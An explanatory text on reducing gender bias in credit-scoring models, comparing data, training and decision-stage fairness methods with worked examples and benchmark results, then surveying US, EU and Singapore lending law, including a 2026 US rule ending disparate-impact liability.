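The most direct remedy for a table with too few women is to collect more of their records. Going from 20 women to 200 cuts the standard error of their estimated repayment rate by about two-thirds. But a lender has no repayment records for people it always refuses, and it can get them only by lending to some of those people. Suppose it approves a random 200 of the women it would normally refuse, and 80 percent of them repay. If it earns 100 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default, the experiment costs 20,000 dollars, and 40 women default. The lender learns these women's repayment rate to within about 5.5 percentage points.

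Resampling is cheaper than collecting new records because it reuses existing ones. For example, a table of 1,000 borrowers might contain 800 men, of whom 640 repaid and 160 defaulted, and 200 women, of whom 180 repaid and 20 defaulted. To make the groups equal in size, an analyst can draw women's records at random, with repeats, until there are 800 (oversampling), or keep a random 200 of the men's records (undersampling).

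When men outnumber women four to one, undersampling discards three-quarters of the men's records, which doubles the standard error of any rate estimated for men. Oversampling keeps every record but counts four copies of a woman's record as four different people, so a flexible model can memorise the few women in the data. The analyst must also set aside the test records before copying, or the same woman can appear in both the training and the test data, making the model look more accurate than it is.

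Both kinds of resampling leave the repayment rates at about 90 percent for women and 80 percent for men. They change only women's share of the data, so they help only where that share matters, roughly under the conditions of the theorem by Ma and colleagues. In the early results of Kelley and colleagues' simulation, resampling by gender removed less than a tenth of the measured discrimination. If women are a fifth of the applicants, a model trained on equal numbers of women and men will make inaccurate predictions for the applicants as a whole.

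### Reweighing

Reweighing keeps every record but gives some of them more weight in training. The weight for group $g$ and outcome $y$ is

$$W(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

The numerator is the share of the table the combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. In the table of 1,000 borrowers, 20 percent are women and 18 percent defaulted, so women who defaulted would be 0.2 × 0.18 = 3.6 percent of the table. They are actually 2 percent, so their weight is 3.6 / 2 = 1.8.

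| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid | 640 | 1.025 | 656 |
| Men who defaulted | 160 | 0.9 | 144 |
| Women who repaid | 180 | 0.911 | 164 |
| Women who defaulted | 20 | 1.8 | 36 |

Reweighing changes the base rate to 82 percent for both groups. It does not change their relative sizes, because women's weights still add up to 200 and men's to 800.

Reweighting can hurt the group that repays better. Suppose a lender's cut-off is an 85 percent predicted chance of repayment, and its model can recognise women, through a gender column or strong proxies, but has no other useful information. Trained on the original table, the model predicts 90 percent for women, so the lender approves them and refuses men. Trained on the reweighted table, it predicts 82 percent for everyone, so the lender refuses women too and men gain nothing.

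Reweighing makes more sense when a group's recorded repayment rate is too low, for example because staff marked some good borrowers as bad. Giving the group's good outcomes more weight then brings the data closer to its true repayment rate. But in nearly all the credit datasets with a usable gender column and repayment data, women default less often than men. Reweighing those datasets by gender would give women's defaults more weight only because women default less often.

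The method has to suit the type of imbalance. Resampling addresses a shortage of women in the data, and reweighing addresses a difference between groups in recorded repayment rates when the analyst has reason to distrust that difference. Neither method adds information about applicants who have little credit history.

### Synthetic records

Instead of copying records, an analyst can generate new ones. The best-known technique is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, which creates more records of the rarer outcome:

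1. Pick a random record with that outcome, $x$.
2. Find its nearest neighbours with the same outcome, often five of them, and pick one at random, $x'$.
3. Place a new record at a random point on the line between the two.

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+u\,(x'-x)$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one defaulter is 30 years old and earns 20,000 dollars, and the other is 34 and earns 24,000, a $u$ of 0.25 gives a new defaulter aged 31 who earns 21,000. Columns such as marital status have no in-between values, so they need a variant of the method that picks an existing category.

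SMOTE balances the number of examples of each outcome without regard to gender, which can make a gender gap worse. Dablain and colleagues measured the average of the gender gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, the two rates that equal odds requires to match. With logistic regression, SMOTE narrowed this average from 11 to 9 percentage points in the German loan data, whose gender column is unreliable, but widened it from 20 to 32 points in the Adult income data.

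The make-up of the Adult data probably explains the second result. About 85 percent of the high earners are men, so most of the synthetic high earners resemble men too. Balancing the outcomes raises the share of high earners from 30 to about 58 percent among men, but only from 11 to about 28 percent among women. The gap in base rates therefore grows from 19 to 30 percentage points.

Dablain and colleagues propose a variant called Fair Oversampling, which adds synthetic records of the rarer outcome to each group separately until both outcomes are equally common within it. For the group that needs fewer additions, the method picks neighbours only from that group, but for the other it can pick them from either group, which blurs the difference between women and men. With logistic regression, the average gap fell to 6 points in the German data and below 2 points in the Adult data.

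Balanced accuracy also improved, rising from 0.68 to 0.74 in the Adult data. This measure averages the share of correct decisions among people with good outcomes and the share among people with bad outcomes. But a lender can get much of that improvement by choosing a sensible cut-off for its original model, since the ordinary cut-off of 50 percent works badly when one outcome is rare.

Applying each method to the 1,000 borrowers shows how differently they change a table:

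| Method | Men repaid / defaulted | Women repaid / defaulted | Women's share | Repayment rate, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 / 160 | 180 / 20 | 20% | 80% / 90% |
| Reweighing | 656 / 144 | 164 / 36 | 20% | 82% / 82% |
| Oversampling women | 640 / 160 | 720 / 80 | 50% | 80% / 90% |
| SMOTE on outcomes | 640 / 729 | 180 / 91 | 17% | 47% / 66% |
| Fair Oversampling | 640 / 640 | 180 / 180 | 22% | 50% / 50% |
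| Full balancing | 640 / 640 | 640 / 640 | 50% | 50% / 50% |

Fair Oversampling barely changes women's share of the training data. Like reweighing, it removes women's better repayment record from that data, and it generates all 160 of its new female defaulters from 20 real ones. Full balancing, which enlarges each combination of group and outcome to the size of the largest of the four, needs 620 synthetic female defaulters.

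#### Choosing how many records to add

Ma and colleagues show that full balancing needn't remove the gap, because good borrowers in the two groups can still have different details. They therefore propose letting the data decide how many synthetic records each combination gets:

1. Start with no synthetic records.
2. Try adding or removing some for one combination at a time, and train a model on each version.
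3. Test each model on real records held back from training, and reject any version that lowers accuracy by more than a set amount.
4. Keep the version with the smallest equal-opportunity gap if it improves on the current one by more than a set minimum.
5. Repeat until no change helps, then check nearby combinations before stopping.

In a simulation with 9,000 training records, they allowed accuracy to fall by at most 1 percentage point. The results are averages of 200 runs:

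| Training data | Equal-opportunity gap | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 points | 61.9% | 0.771 |
| Full balancing, reweighted | 23.6 points | 73.5% | 0.792 |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% | 0.813 |
| Adaptive, reweighted | 16.7 points | 73.1% | 0.806 |
| Adaptive, SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% | 0.821 |

The adaptive method halved the gap, but the remaining gap of 14.5 points is still large. The rise in accuracy is partly due to the makeup of the test data. Only a third of the training records had good outcomes, compared with half of the test records, so a model trained on the original data was bound to approve too few people. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the mix of outcomes, rose much less. The test data also had equal numbers from each group, which favours methods that give the groups equal weight. The original model may still be more accurate on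 real applicants.

The method also narrowed the gap between men and women in criminal records, mostly with its first change to the data. No one has yet reported a test on loans. All the balancing methods gave erratic results when a group had very few real records, so the adaptive method is no substitute for collecting data.

### Changing the training

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A lender can add a penalty for unfairness:

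$$\min_f\; L(f)+\eta\,U(f)$$

Training can minimize $L+\eta U$, where $L$ is the model's error, $U$ is a measure of unfairness, such as the gap in approval rates, and $\eta$ is the weight given to unfairness. Suppose model A has an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.10, while model B has an error of 0.21 and a gap of 0.03. With $\eta=0.1$, A has the lower score, 0.210 against 0.213, so training favors A. With $\eta=0.2$, the scores are 0.220 and 0.216, so training favors B. The *prejudice remover* uses this method, with a $U$ that measures how much gender and the outcome reveal about each other.

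A constraint is stricter, because it rules out any model whose gap exceeds a limit. One common method, *exponentiated gradient reduction*, turns the problem into a series of ordinary training runs. After each run, it raises the penalty for errors that widen the gap and trains again. The result is a mixture of models, one of which is picked at random for each applicant, so two people with identical files can get different decisions. *AdaFair* instead combines many small models into one. Each new model gives more weight to records that the earlier models got wrong, and extra weight where those models have treated a group unfairly.

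These methods usually need customers' gender only during training. But a model that can't use gender in its decisions can raise women's approval rate only by scoring applicants higher for characteristics that are more common among women. This also helps men who have those characteristics, and it doesn't help women who lack them.

Hurlin and colleagues describe a different method, proposed by Pope and Sydnor in 2011, for removing the effect of proxies. The lender trains a model with gender, then ignores the gender term when it scores applicants. In the earlier occupation example, where women repaid 5 points more often and the occupation itself made no difference, a model without gender added 2.5 points for a mostly female occupation. Pope and Sydnor's method would add nothing, because the gender term absorbs the whole effect. The method protects women if the proxies lower their scores, but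 here it would remove the partial increase in their scores that reflects their better repayment.

#### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses two neural networks. The first, the predictor, estimates whether an applicant will repay. The second, the adversary, receives that estimate and the true outcome and tries to guess the applicant's gender. Training improves the adversary's guesses, while it adjusts the predictor's weights $W$ in the direction that lowers

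$$L_P-\alpha L_A$$

where $L_P$ is the predictor's error, $L_A$ is the adversary's error and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The predictor therefore does best if it predicts repayment well but gives the adversary little to work with. Because the adversary already knows who repaid, the predictor has to hide only information about gender beyond what repayment reveals. This pushes the model towards equal odds.

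Adversarial training can make decisions much less fair when the dataset is small. In the German data, Dablain and colleagues found an average equal-odds gap of about 60 points after adversarial training, compared with 11 points for a plain logistic regression. In the much larger Adult data, the gap after adversarial training was 6 points.

#### Fairness that disappears on new data

A model can also satisfy a fairness constraint in training and violate it on new applicants. If a table has only 20 women who defaulted, a flexible model can memorise all 20 and show no gap between women and men on the training data. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found this problem in neural networks trained on an imbalanced set of celebrity photographs. The difference between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalised odds as for classification error. Loan tables have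 far fewer columns than photographs have pixels, so the problem may be smaller in credit.

Deng and colleagues reduce unfairness by requiring a wider margin for rare cases, which means the model must place them further from the boundary between approval and refusal. In their theory, the best margin is proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is a sample size adjusted for the groups within each outcome. If one outcome has a sixteenth of the other's adjusted sample size, its margin is twice as wide. The smaller group within each outcome can also be given a little extra margin. A lender can combine this method with other training methods and doesn't need to know an applicant's gender when making a decision.

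### Separate cut-offs for each group

The simplest change to a finished model is to give women and men different score cut-offs. The lender scores a set of past borrowers whose gender and outcomes it knows, tries pairs of cut-offs, and keeps the most profitable pair that meets its fairness limit. The lender doesn't have to retrain the model, but it must know each new applicant's gender.

The cost depends on why the groups differ. In the earlier example, the scores were correct, but 30 percent of group B had missed a payment, compared with 10 percent of group A. The lender approved 92 percent of the good borrowers in A and 76 percent in B. With 1,000 applicants in each group, it can close that gap by also approving about 205 of the 300 people in B with a missed payment. About 61 of them would default. If a repaid loan earns 100 dollars and a default costs 900, the lender would lose about 41,000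 dollars on these extra loans, roughly half its original profit of 80,000.

The lender would also have to draw lots, because all 300 people have the same score. The *equalized odds processor* works on the same principle and calculates the probabilities for such lotteries. *Reject option classification* approves people from the disadvantaged group whose scores fall in an uncertain band, say between 0.4 and 0.6, and refuses everyone else in the band. A lender with a cut-off of 0.9 would need to place the band around 0.9 instead, or it would approve people who are as likely to default as to repay.

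#### CGAP's trials with two banks

Separate cut-offs can also correct for scores that are wrong for one group, in which case they need not involve a trade-off. Caire and Fernandez Vidal tested this on 15,138 "buy now, pay later" loans from TymeBank, a digital bank in South Africa. The bank's score doesn't use gender, and in most score bands women defaulted 1 to 2 percentage points less often than men, though not in the safest band.

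All 15,138 people had received loans, and 7 percent had defaulted. The researchers asked how many of them the bank could still have approved if it had wanted a default rate of 5 percent:

| Strategy | Women approved | Men approved | Default rate, women | Default rate, men | Everyone approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, no gender | 78.6% | 78.9% | 4.3% | 6.4% | 78.7% |
| Separate cut-offs, no gender in the score | 88.5% | 68.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 82.1% |
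| Gender in the score, one cut-off | 84.6% | 75.4% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 81.6% |
| Separate models and cut-offs | 89.6% | 69.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 83.2% |

All three strategies that used gender allowed more loans in total at the same overall risk. Because of inframarginality, equal default rates don't prove that the bank would hold women and men to the same standard. But replacing the single cut-off with separate ones for women and men adds women whose default rate is about 11 percent and drops men whose rate is about 16 percent, so the bank would replace riskier borrowers with safer ones. Most of the men who lost loans would still have repaid them.

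The simulation can't show what would happen if a bank lent to women it now refuses, because nobody knows how they would repay. AB Bank Zambia provides some evidence from real use. In 2019 it introduced a microloan scorecard that used 14 characteristics, including gender, and gave women extra points worth about 5 percent of the maximum score. Women received 57 percent of loans in 2012–2019 and 60 percent of the roughly 16,500 loans issued with the scorecard from 2020 to 2023. Their default rate fell from 5 to 3.5 percent, and men's fell from 7 to 3.5 percent.

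The points probably helped, but the evidence only compares two periods, without a control group. Women's share could have risen because more women applied. Default rates fell partly because the bank sent riskier applicants through a longer traditional assessment, and the new figures exclude those loans.

### Neutralising one column

A lender can also stop a single column from affecting decisions. Hurlin and colleagues use their plots to find columns that change the result of the fairness test. They then give every applicant the same value in one of those columns, without retraining the model, and record the model's fairness and predictive performance. After trying each column and value, they discard any version that another version beats on both measures. The lender needs applicants' gender only for the fairness tests.

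In a logistic regression, this replaces the column's term $b_jx_j$ with a constant. If having a telephone raises the log-odds of repayment by 0.4, setting everyone to "no telephone" lowers each telephone owner's score by 0.4 and doesn't change anyone else's. The lender then has to check its cut-off, or it will approve fewer people just because their scores fell.

Hurlin and colleagues report that fixing a column's value in a finished model balanced fairness and performance better than retraining the model. One likely reason is that when a lender deletes a proxy for gender and retrains, the software can shift the weight to the next-best proxy. Fixing the value in a finished model prevents this. The drawback is that the scores no longer match repayment rates exactly, because the other weights were estimated with the neutralised column still in use.

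Neutralising a single column works best when that column causes most of the unfairness. If dozens of weak proxies each contribute a little, neutralising one of them may change almost nothing.

### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

Several models can predict repayment about equally well and still approve different people. A less discriminatory algorithm is one that predicts about as well as the lender's model but has smaller gaps between groups, and a lender can search for it systematically:

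1. Decide in advance which gap to measure and how much accuracy or profit to give up.
2. Train many models with different columns, settings, penalties for unfairness and random starting points.
3. Measure each model's performance and gap on records held back from training.
4. Discard every model that another one beats on both counts.
5. Choose the model with the smallest gap among those that perform well enough, and test it again on fresh records.

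There is some evidence that a fairer model can be about as accurate as a less fair one. When Hurlin and colleagues varied the settings of a decision tree, they found two trees with almost identical accuracy, only one of which passed the test for statistical parity. Kelley and colleagues' early results from using gender data to help choose settings also support this. The final model doesn't need gender as an input, but the lender needs gender data for testing.

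The last step is important because, in a large search, a model can look the fairest by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 5 points, and the test measures each gap with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. The fairest-looking model will appear to have a gap of about zero. In practice the errors are related, since every model is tested on the same people, so the effect is smaller, but the chosen model will still tend to look fairer than it is.

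A search also can't supply missing information. If the same customer details predict different outcomes for women and men, no model that leaves out gender can score both groups correctly, and the search can only find a better compromise between them.

### How the methods compare on credit data

Kozodoi and colleagues compared eight methods on seven credit datasets with 1,000 to 307,511 records each. The protected group was borrowers under 25, not women. The researchers trained models on 60 percent of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and compared the results with those of a model built only for profit. The *disparate impact remover* in the table changes each column so that its values have the same distribution in both groups. For example, anyone who earns more than 70 percent of their own group gets the same income value, whichever group they are in. The *meta fair algorithm* trains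 a model under a fairness constraint, and *Platt scaling* recalibrates the scores for each group separately.

| Method | Changes | Profit | Statistical-parity gap | Equal-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Data | −23.0% | −66.0% | −61.2% |
| Disparate impact remover | Data | −10.6% | −5.3% | −4.5% |
| Prejudice remover | Training | −4.3% | −11.5% | −9.4% |
| Adversarial training | Training | −13.9% | −9.4% | −3.0% |
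| Meta fair algorithm | Training | −7.3% | +7.5% | +20.9% |
| Reject option classification | Decisions | −30.7% | −74.8% | −74.6% |
| Equalized odds processor | Decisions | −59.7% | −25.8% | +11.1% |
| Platt scaling by group | Decisions | −27.0% | +85.3% | +108.5% |

Reject option classification and reweighing narrowed the gaps most, but they cost about 31 and 23 percent of the profit. The equalized odds processor cost more than half of the profit and widened the gap it was supposed to close. Gaps in sufficiency grew with all eight methods, even Platt scaling, which aims at sufficiency. These figures are averages of percentage changes, so a dataset with a tiny original gap can strongly affect them.

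Kozodoi and colleagues are more optimistic about smaller corrections. When they chose the best results from all the methods, reducing the equal-odds gap below 0.2 cost an average of 4.9 percent of profit, while removing it completely cost more than 35 percent. But 0.2 is a lenient target, since a lender could approve 80 percent of the good older borrowers and only about 60 percent of the good young ones and still come close to meeting it. The researchers also used the test results to pick the best combinations, so a lender choosing in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

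#### A smaller cost in Romanian loans

Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, tested 12 methods on the German data and on 21,568 loans from a Romanian bank, comparing borrowers under 25 with older ones. On the Romanian loans, an uncorrected logistic regression approved about 72 percent of older borrowers and 13 percent of those under 25. Reweighing changed these rates to about 70 and 57 percent and reduced profit only from 0.321 to 0.319.

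Part of the contrast with the 23 percent loss in the larger comparison probably comes from how the studies calculate profit. Moldovan's figures appear to be profit per approved loan, which ignores good borrowers whom the lender turns away. Kozodoi and colleagues leave out the income from those borrowers and also subtract it as a cost. Young people were also only 4 percent of the Romanian borrowers, so even large changes in their approvals had little effect on the total.

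The Romanian results also show how a correction can harm the people it is meant to help. About a quarter of the young borrowers defaulted, compared with 5 percent of the older ones. After reject option classification, good borrowers in both age groups had nearly the same chance of approval. But among people who would default, the young were about 28 percentage points more likely than older ones to get a loan. Some lenders might accept this to give good young borrowers a chance, but the harm falls partly on young people who end up in debt.

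Reweighing had a similar side effect. The model approved good young borrowers 15 points less often than good older ones, and bad young borrowers 10 points more often than bad older ones. These opposite gaps mostly cancel out in the average equal-odds gap, which was less than 3 points, so the model looks nearly fair by that measure.

Other methods achieved equality by barely screening applicants. The disparate impact remover approved nearly everyone and had a balanced accuracy of 0.507, where 0.5 is no better than chance at separating good borrowers from bad. The prejudice remover, which had the lowest cost in the larger comparison, gave unstable results and a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5 on the Romanian loans. A method's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

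#### A benchmark by gender

*An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* compares six methods on five credit datasets with sex as the protected attribute. It recommends AdaFair, which had the highest accuracy on four of the five. In the Taiwanese credit card data, for example, AdaFair was right 82 percent of the time with a 0.6-point gap between women's and men's predicted outcomes, compared with 73 percent and 3.1 points for an ordinary decision tree.

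That comparison favors AdaFair, which combines many small models, while the ordinary models were single ones with default settings. Combining models usually improves accuracy whether or not fairness is a goal, so a better test would also include a conventional combination of models. On the PAKDD data, AdaFair scored best on most measures because it gave every customer the same prediction, which made all its gaps zero and its balanced accuracy 0.5.

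The same thing happened with *learning fair representations*, which recodes the data to hide group membership. Combined with a neural network, it left no gap between groups in approval rates or equal odds on the German loans and on records from a Central Asian fintech company, but its balanced accuracy was again 0.5. A lender that ranked methods by fairness scores alone would choose a model that assesses credit no better than guessing.

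The equalized odds processor did better here than in the comparison by age. With a neural network on the Taiwanese data, it cut the gap in predicted outcomes from 5.2 to 1.4 points, while balanced accuracy fell only from 0.611 to 0.607. On the PAKDD data, the gap fell from 6.6 to 1.2 points, though no model there predicted much better than chance. On the German data, the gap grew from 6.7 to 8.8 points, but that dataset's gender column is wrong and the test set had only 300 people. Every result in the benchmark comes from a single split into training and test data, so some of the differences between methods may be due to luck.

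## What the law allows and what lenders do

Most methods for reducing unfairness need data on gender at some stage, so the law limits which of them a lender can use. A lender has to know whether it may record an applicant's gender, use that record to test a model, and let gender affect the decision.

| Regime | Record gender? | Test a model with it? | Use it in the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, most mortgages | Yes, usually compulsory | Yes | No |
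| US, other consumer loans | Only for a self-test | Yes, with self-test data or estimates | No |
| European Union | Yes, under data protection rules | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the lender can justify it |

### Gender under US credit law

Only Congress can change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules for applying it. Regulation B bars lenders from considering sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), and the 2026 amendments left that paragraph unchanged. The CFPB's current commentary allows only one protected attribute, age, as a variable in a scoring system, and age may not count against elderly applicants. A US lender therefore can't add a gender column, train separate models for women and men, or give them different cut-offs, even if women would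 benefit.

For most consumer loans, lenders may not ask about an applicant's sex. Mortgages are the main exception. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*, lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must generally collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. Congress also ordered data collection on small-business loans. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule of 1 May 2026 narrowed the requirements for those loans, dropping the data on prices and reasons for refusal that outsiders would need to study unfair terms. The CFPB's notice gives lenders until 1 January 2028 to comply.

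For other loans, a lender may ask about sex to run a self-test, a check of its own compliance. The Federal Reserve (2003), which then wrote Regulation B, created this exception. The lender may use the answers only for the test, not to judge creditworthiness. If it corrects any likely violation it finds, regulators and applicants generally can't obtain the results to use against it. This protection doesn't cover an analysis of existing loan files, such as one that estimates gender from first names.

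Kelley and colleagues assumed in their simulation that US lenders can neither collect nor use applicants' gender. This leaves out the self-test but describes practice fairly well. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work on discrimination in US lending. They found that outside mortgages, lenders generally don't have applicants' self-reported race, although they could collect it. Regulators accept estimates of race from surnames and addresses, which gives lenders a reason to avoid asking. Lenders often lack data on sex and disability too.

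### European Union

An EU lender can record gender and use it to test its models, but can't base a decision on it. Directive 2004/113/EC bans direct sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, including credit. It also bans indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact in US law, but the directive bans it explicitly, so nobody disputes that the ban applies.

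The ban on direct discrimination also protects men. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled on a scoring system that gave men fewer points than women. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, had refused a man credit for an online purchase because of a score based on gender, age, native language and place of residence, without looking at his own income or payment record. The tribunal ordered the company to stop, under threat of a 100,000-euro fine. EU lenders therefore can't put gender into their models, even though doing so helped women in the Home Credit and car loan simulations.

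The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats gender and ethnicity differently. It bans the use of special categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. Gender isn't one of these categories, so a lender needs only an ordinary legal basis to record it, such as a legitimate interest in checking for discrimination, and must not keep more data than the purpose requires. An EU lender can therefore measure a gender gap fairly easily but may struggle to measure an ethnic one.

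The regulation also restricts decisions made entirely by software. If a computer refuses a loan application, the applicant can usually ask for human review and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as a fully automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A newer Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, bars lenders from using special categories of data to assess creditworthiness.

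#### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess.

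Representative data needn't contain equal numbers of women and men. If a fifth of a lender's applicants are women, a table with the same share represents those applicants, and raising the share to half would make it less representative. The duty is more useful for finding groups that are missing from the records because the lender used to refuse them. It does little about thin files, which can harm a group even when the table represents it in the right proportion.

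Developers can't look for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity, so the Act contains an exception to the ban on processing special categories of data. A developer may use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't be enough. The developer must limit access to the data, not share it, and delete it after correcting the bias. Gender isn't a special category, so developers don't need the exception to use data on it.

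The original 2024 text applied these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so lenders should check for amendments before relying on the original date.

### Singapore

Singapore has no general law against sex discrimination in lending. In 2018, its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published non-binding principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms. Under these principles, a firm should be able to justify its use of personal attributes in automated decisions, and its decisions should not systematically disadvantage a group without justification.

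A lender in Singapore could therefore include gender if it showed that doing so made the scores more accurate, whether women's scores rose or fell.

### The US rule of 2026

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) describes the three steps of such a case. If a lender's model approved 60 percent of women and 75 percent of men, an applicant would first have to show that the model caused this gap. The lender would then have to justify the model on business grounds, for example by showing that it predicts default well. The applicant could still win by showing that an alternative, such as a model that approves 68 percent of women and predicts default just as well, would meet the same business need.

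The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published its proposal to remove the effects test (CFPB, 2025) on 13 November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the text as proposed on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. The new text states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. The CFPB now treats a neutral criterion as unlawful only if it is a proxy that the lender designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected attribute.

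The column for length of credit history, for example, can lower the scores of women who have always used a spouse's card. A lender with a large gender gap might have had to justify the column and consider alternatives under the old text. It now breaks the rule only if it chose the column in order to hurt women.

The word "advantaging" is a problem for lenders that want to reduce gaps. If a lender picks one of two equally accurate models because it approves more women, someone could argue that its columns are proxies applied with the intention of advantaging women. It's unclear under the rule whether that argument would succeed. Commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race or sex to check their own decisions. It declined because the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and it can't tell lenders how to follow other laws.

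#### The government's reasons and the objections

The rule follows an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order also required the Federal Trade Commission and other enforcers of credit law to review pending cases that relied on disparate-impact liability.

The CFPB's main argument concerns the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" sex and other attributes. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, partly because it forbids actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. That phrase describes a result, whatever the motive. The credit statute contains no such phrase. The Federal Reserve's original 1977 rule relied only on the record of Congress's deliberations, including a Senate report stating that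 courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

Opponents answer that the Supreme Court held in the same decision that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans covers disparate impact, even though that section doesn't mention results either. The Bureau replies that this section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, sex and similar attributes, an exemption that would be pointless unless using neutral factors could break the law. The exemptions in the credit statute, by contrast, concern direct use of a protected attribute, such as age in a scoring system. The difference is real, but the Court gave so little reasoning on the home-loan section that it is hard to predict how it would read the credit statute.

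Opponents also point to the Act's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts setting them to consider how far a violation was intentional. This suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB reads the provision as referring to degrees of intent, from recklessness to deliberate harm.

Lower courts give opponents some support, but less than they sometimes imply. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently read the credit statute as covering disparate impact. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that read it that way and two that assumed it without deciding. The Supreme Court set aside one of the first two decisions on other grounds. The CFPB argues that none of the four courts analysed the statute's text closely.

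The CFPB fears that lenders worried about disparate impact will consider race and sex when they design policies, which may raise constitutional problems, and will avoid new methods that could expand credit. Opponents reply that intent is hard to prove when software makes the decision. Their argument is stronger for the problems in this field, because a model that overestimates women's risk by pooling their records with men's does so without anybody intending it, and under the new rule those women have no claim.

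#### The statute and the lawsuits

The CFPB can change Regulation B but not the Act. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges don't have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. A borrower can therefore still sue for disparate impact and ask a court to find that the Act allows such claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

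Borrowers may have trouble getting compensation for decisions lenders made while the rule was in force, even if courts later reject it. The Act protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, including a rule that a court later strikes down.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May with the non-profit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. The companies sell statistical analysis and software for fair-lending compliance (Mayer Brown, 2026), so they have a commercial interest in the old rule. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact liability* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, contradicts the Act and was issued without following required procedures. They also argue that the CFPB's acting director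 was invalidly appointed, which could invalidate the rule without any ruling on disparate impact.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second case in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer reports that they object to the end of the effects test, a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, and new limits on special credit programs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as widening an existing legal battle.

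#### Special credit programs

Special purpose credit programs used to be the main way for a US lender to consider gender lawfully. Under the old rule, a commercial lender could set up a program for women if they would probably be denied the credit or get it on worse terms under its usual standards. The lender needed a written plan but did not have to prove this case by case.

Commercial lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join credit access programs. They may still use other protected attributes, such as religion, but only with evidence that each participant would have gone without credit because of that attribute. The outright ban doesn't cover programs run by non-profit organisations or authorised by law. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the CFPB then withdrew its 2020 guidance on designing these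 programs, calling it "now outdated".

The change rules out one possible use of the research on women's repayment. In the trial with TymeBank, separate cut-offs let the bank lend to more people at the same risk. A US bank might have tried something similar through a special program for women it had turned down under its ordinary scoring. Now it would have to select applicants by some other characteristic, such as having no credit history of their own, and accept men who share it.

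### Other laws that still reach disparate impact

The CFPB's rule leaves the Fair Housing Act unchanged, so disparate impact still applies to mortgages. The Act doesn't cover credit cards, car loans or most personal loans, where much automated lending happens, so state law matters more for these. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, so a lender that operates nationally can't simply stop checking its models.

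In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended, which lowered the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants. The attorney general also alleged that the company automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and failed to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement required Earnest to set up a system for testing them. No court ruled on the allegations, and none of them concerned gender. But the college default rate is a clear example of a proxy. It describes the applicant's classmates, so a safe borrower can't improve it by repaying on time.

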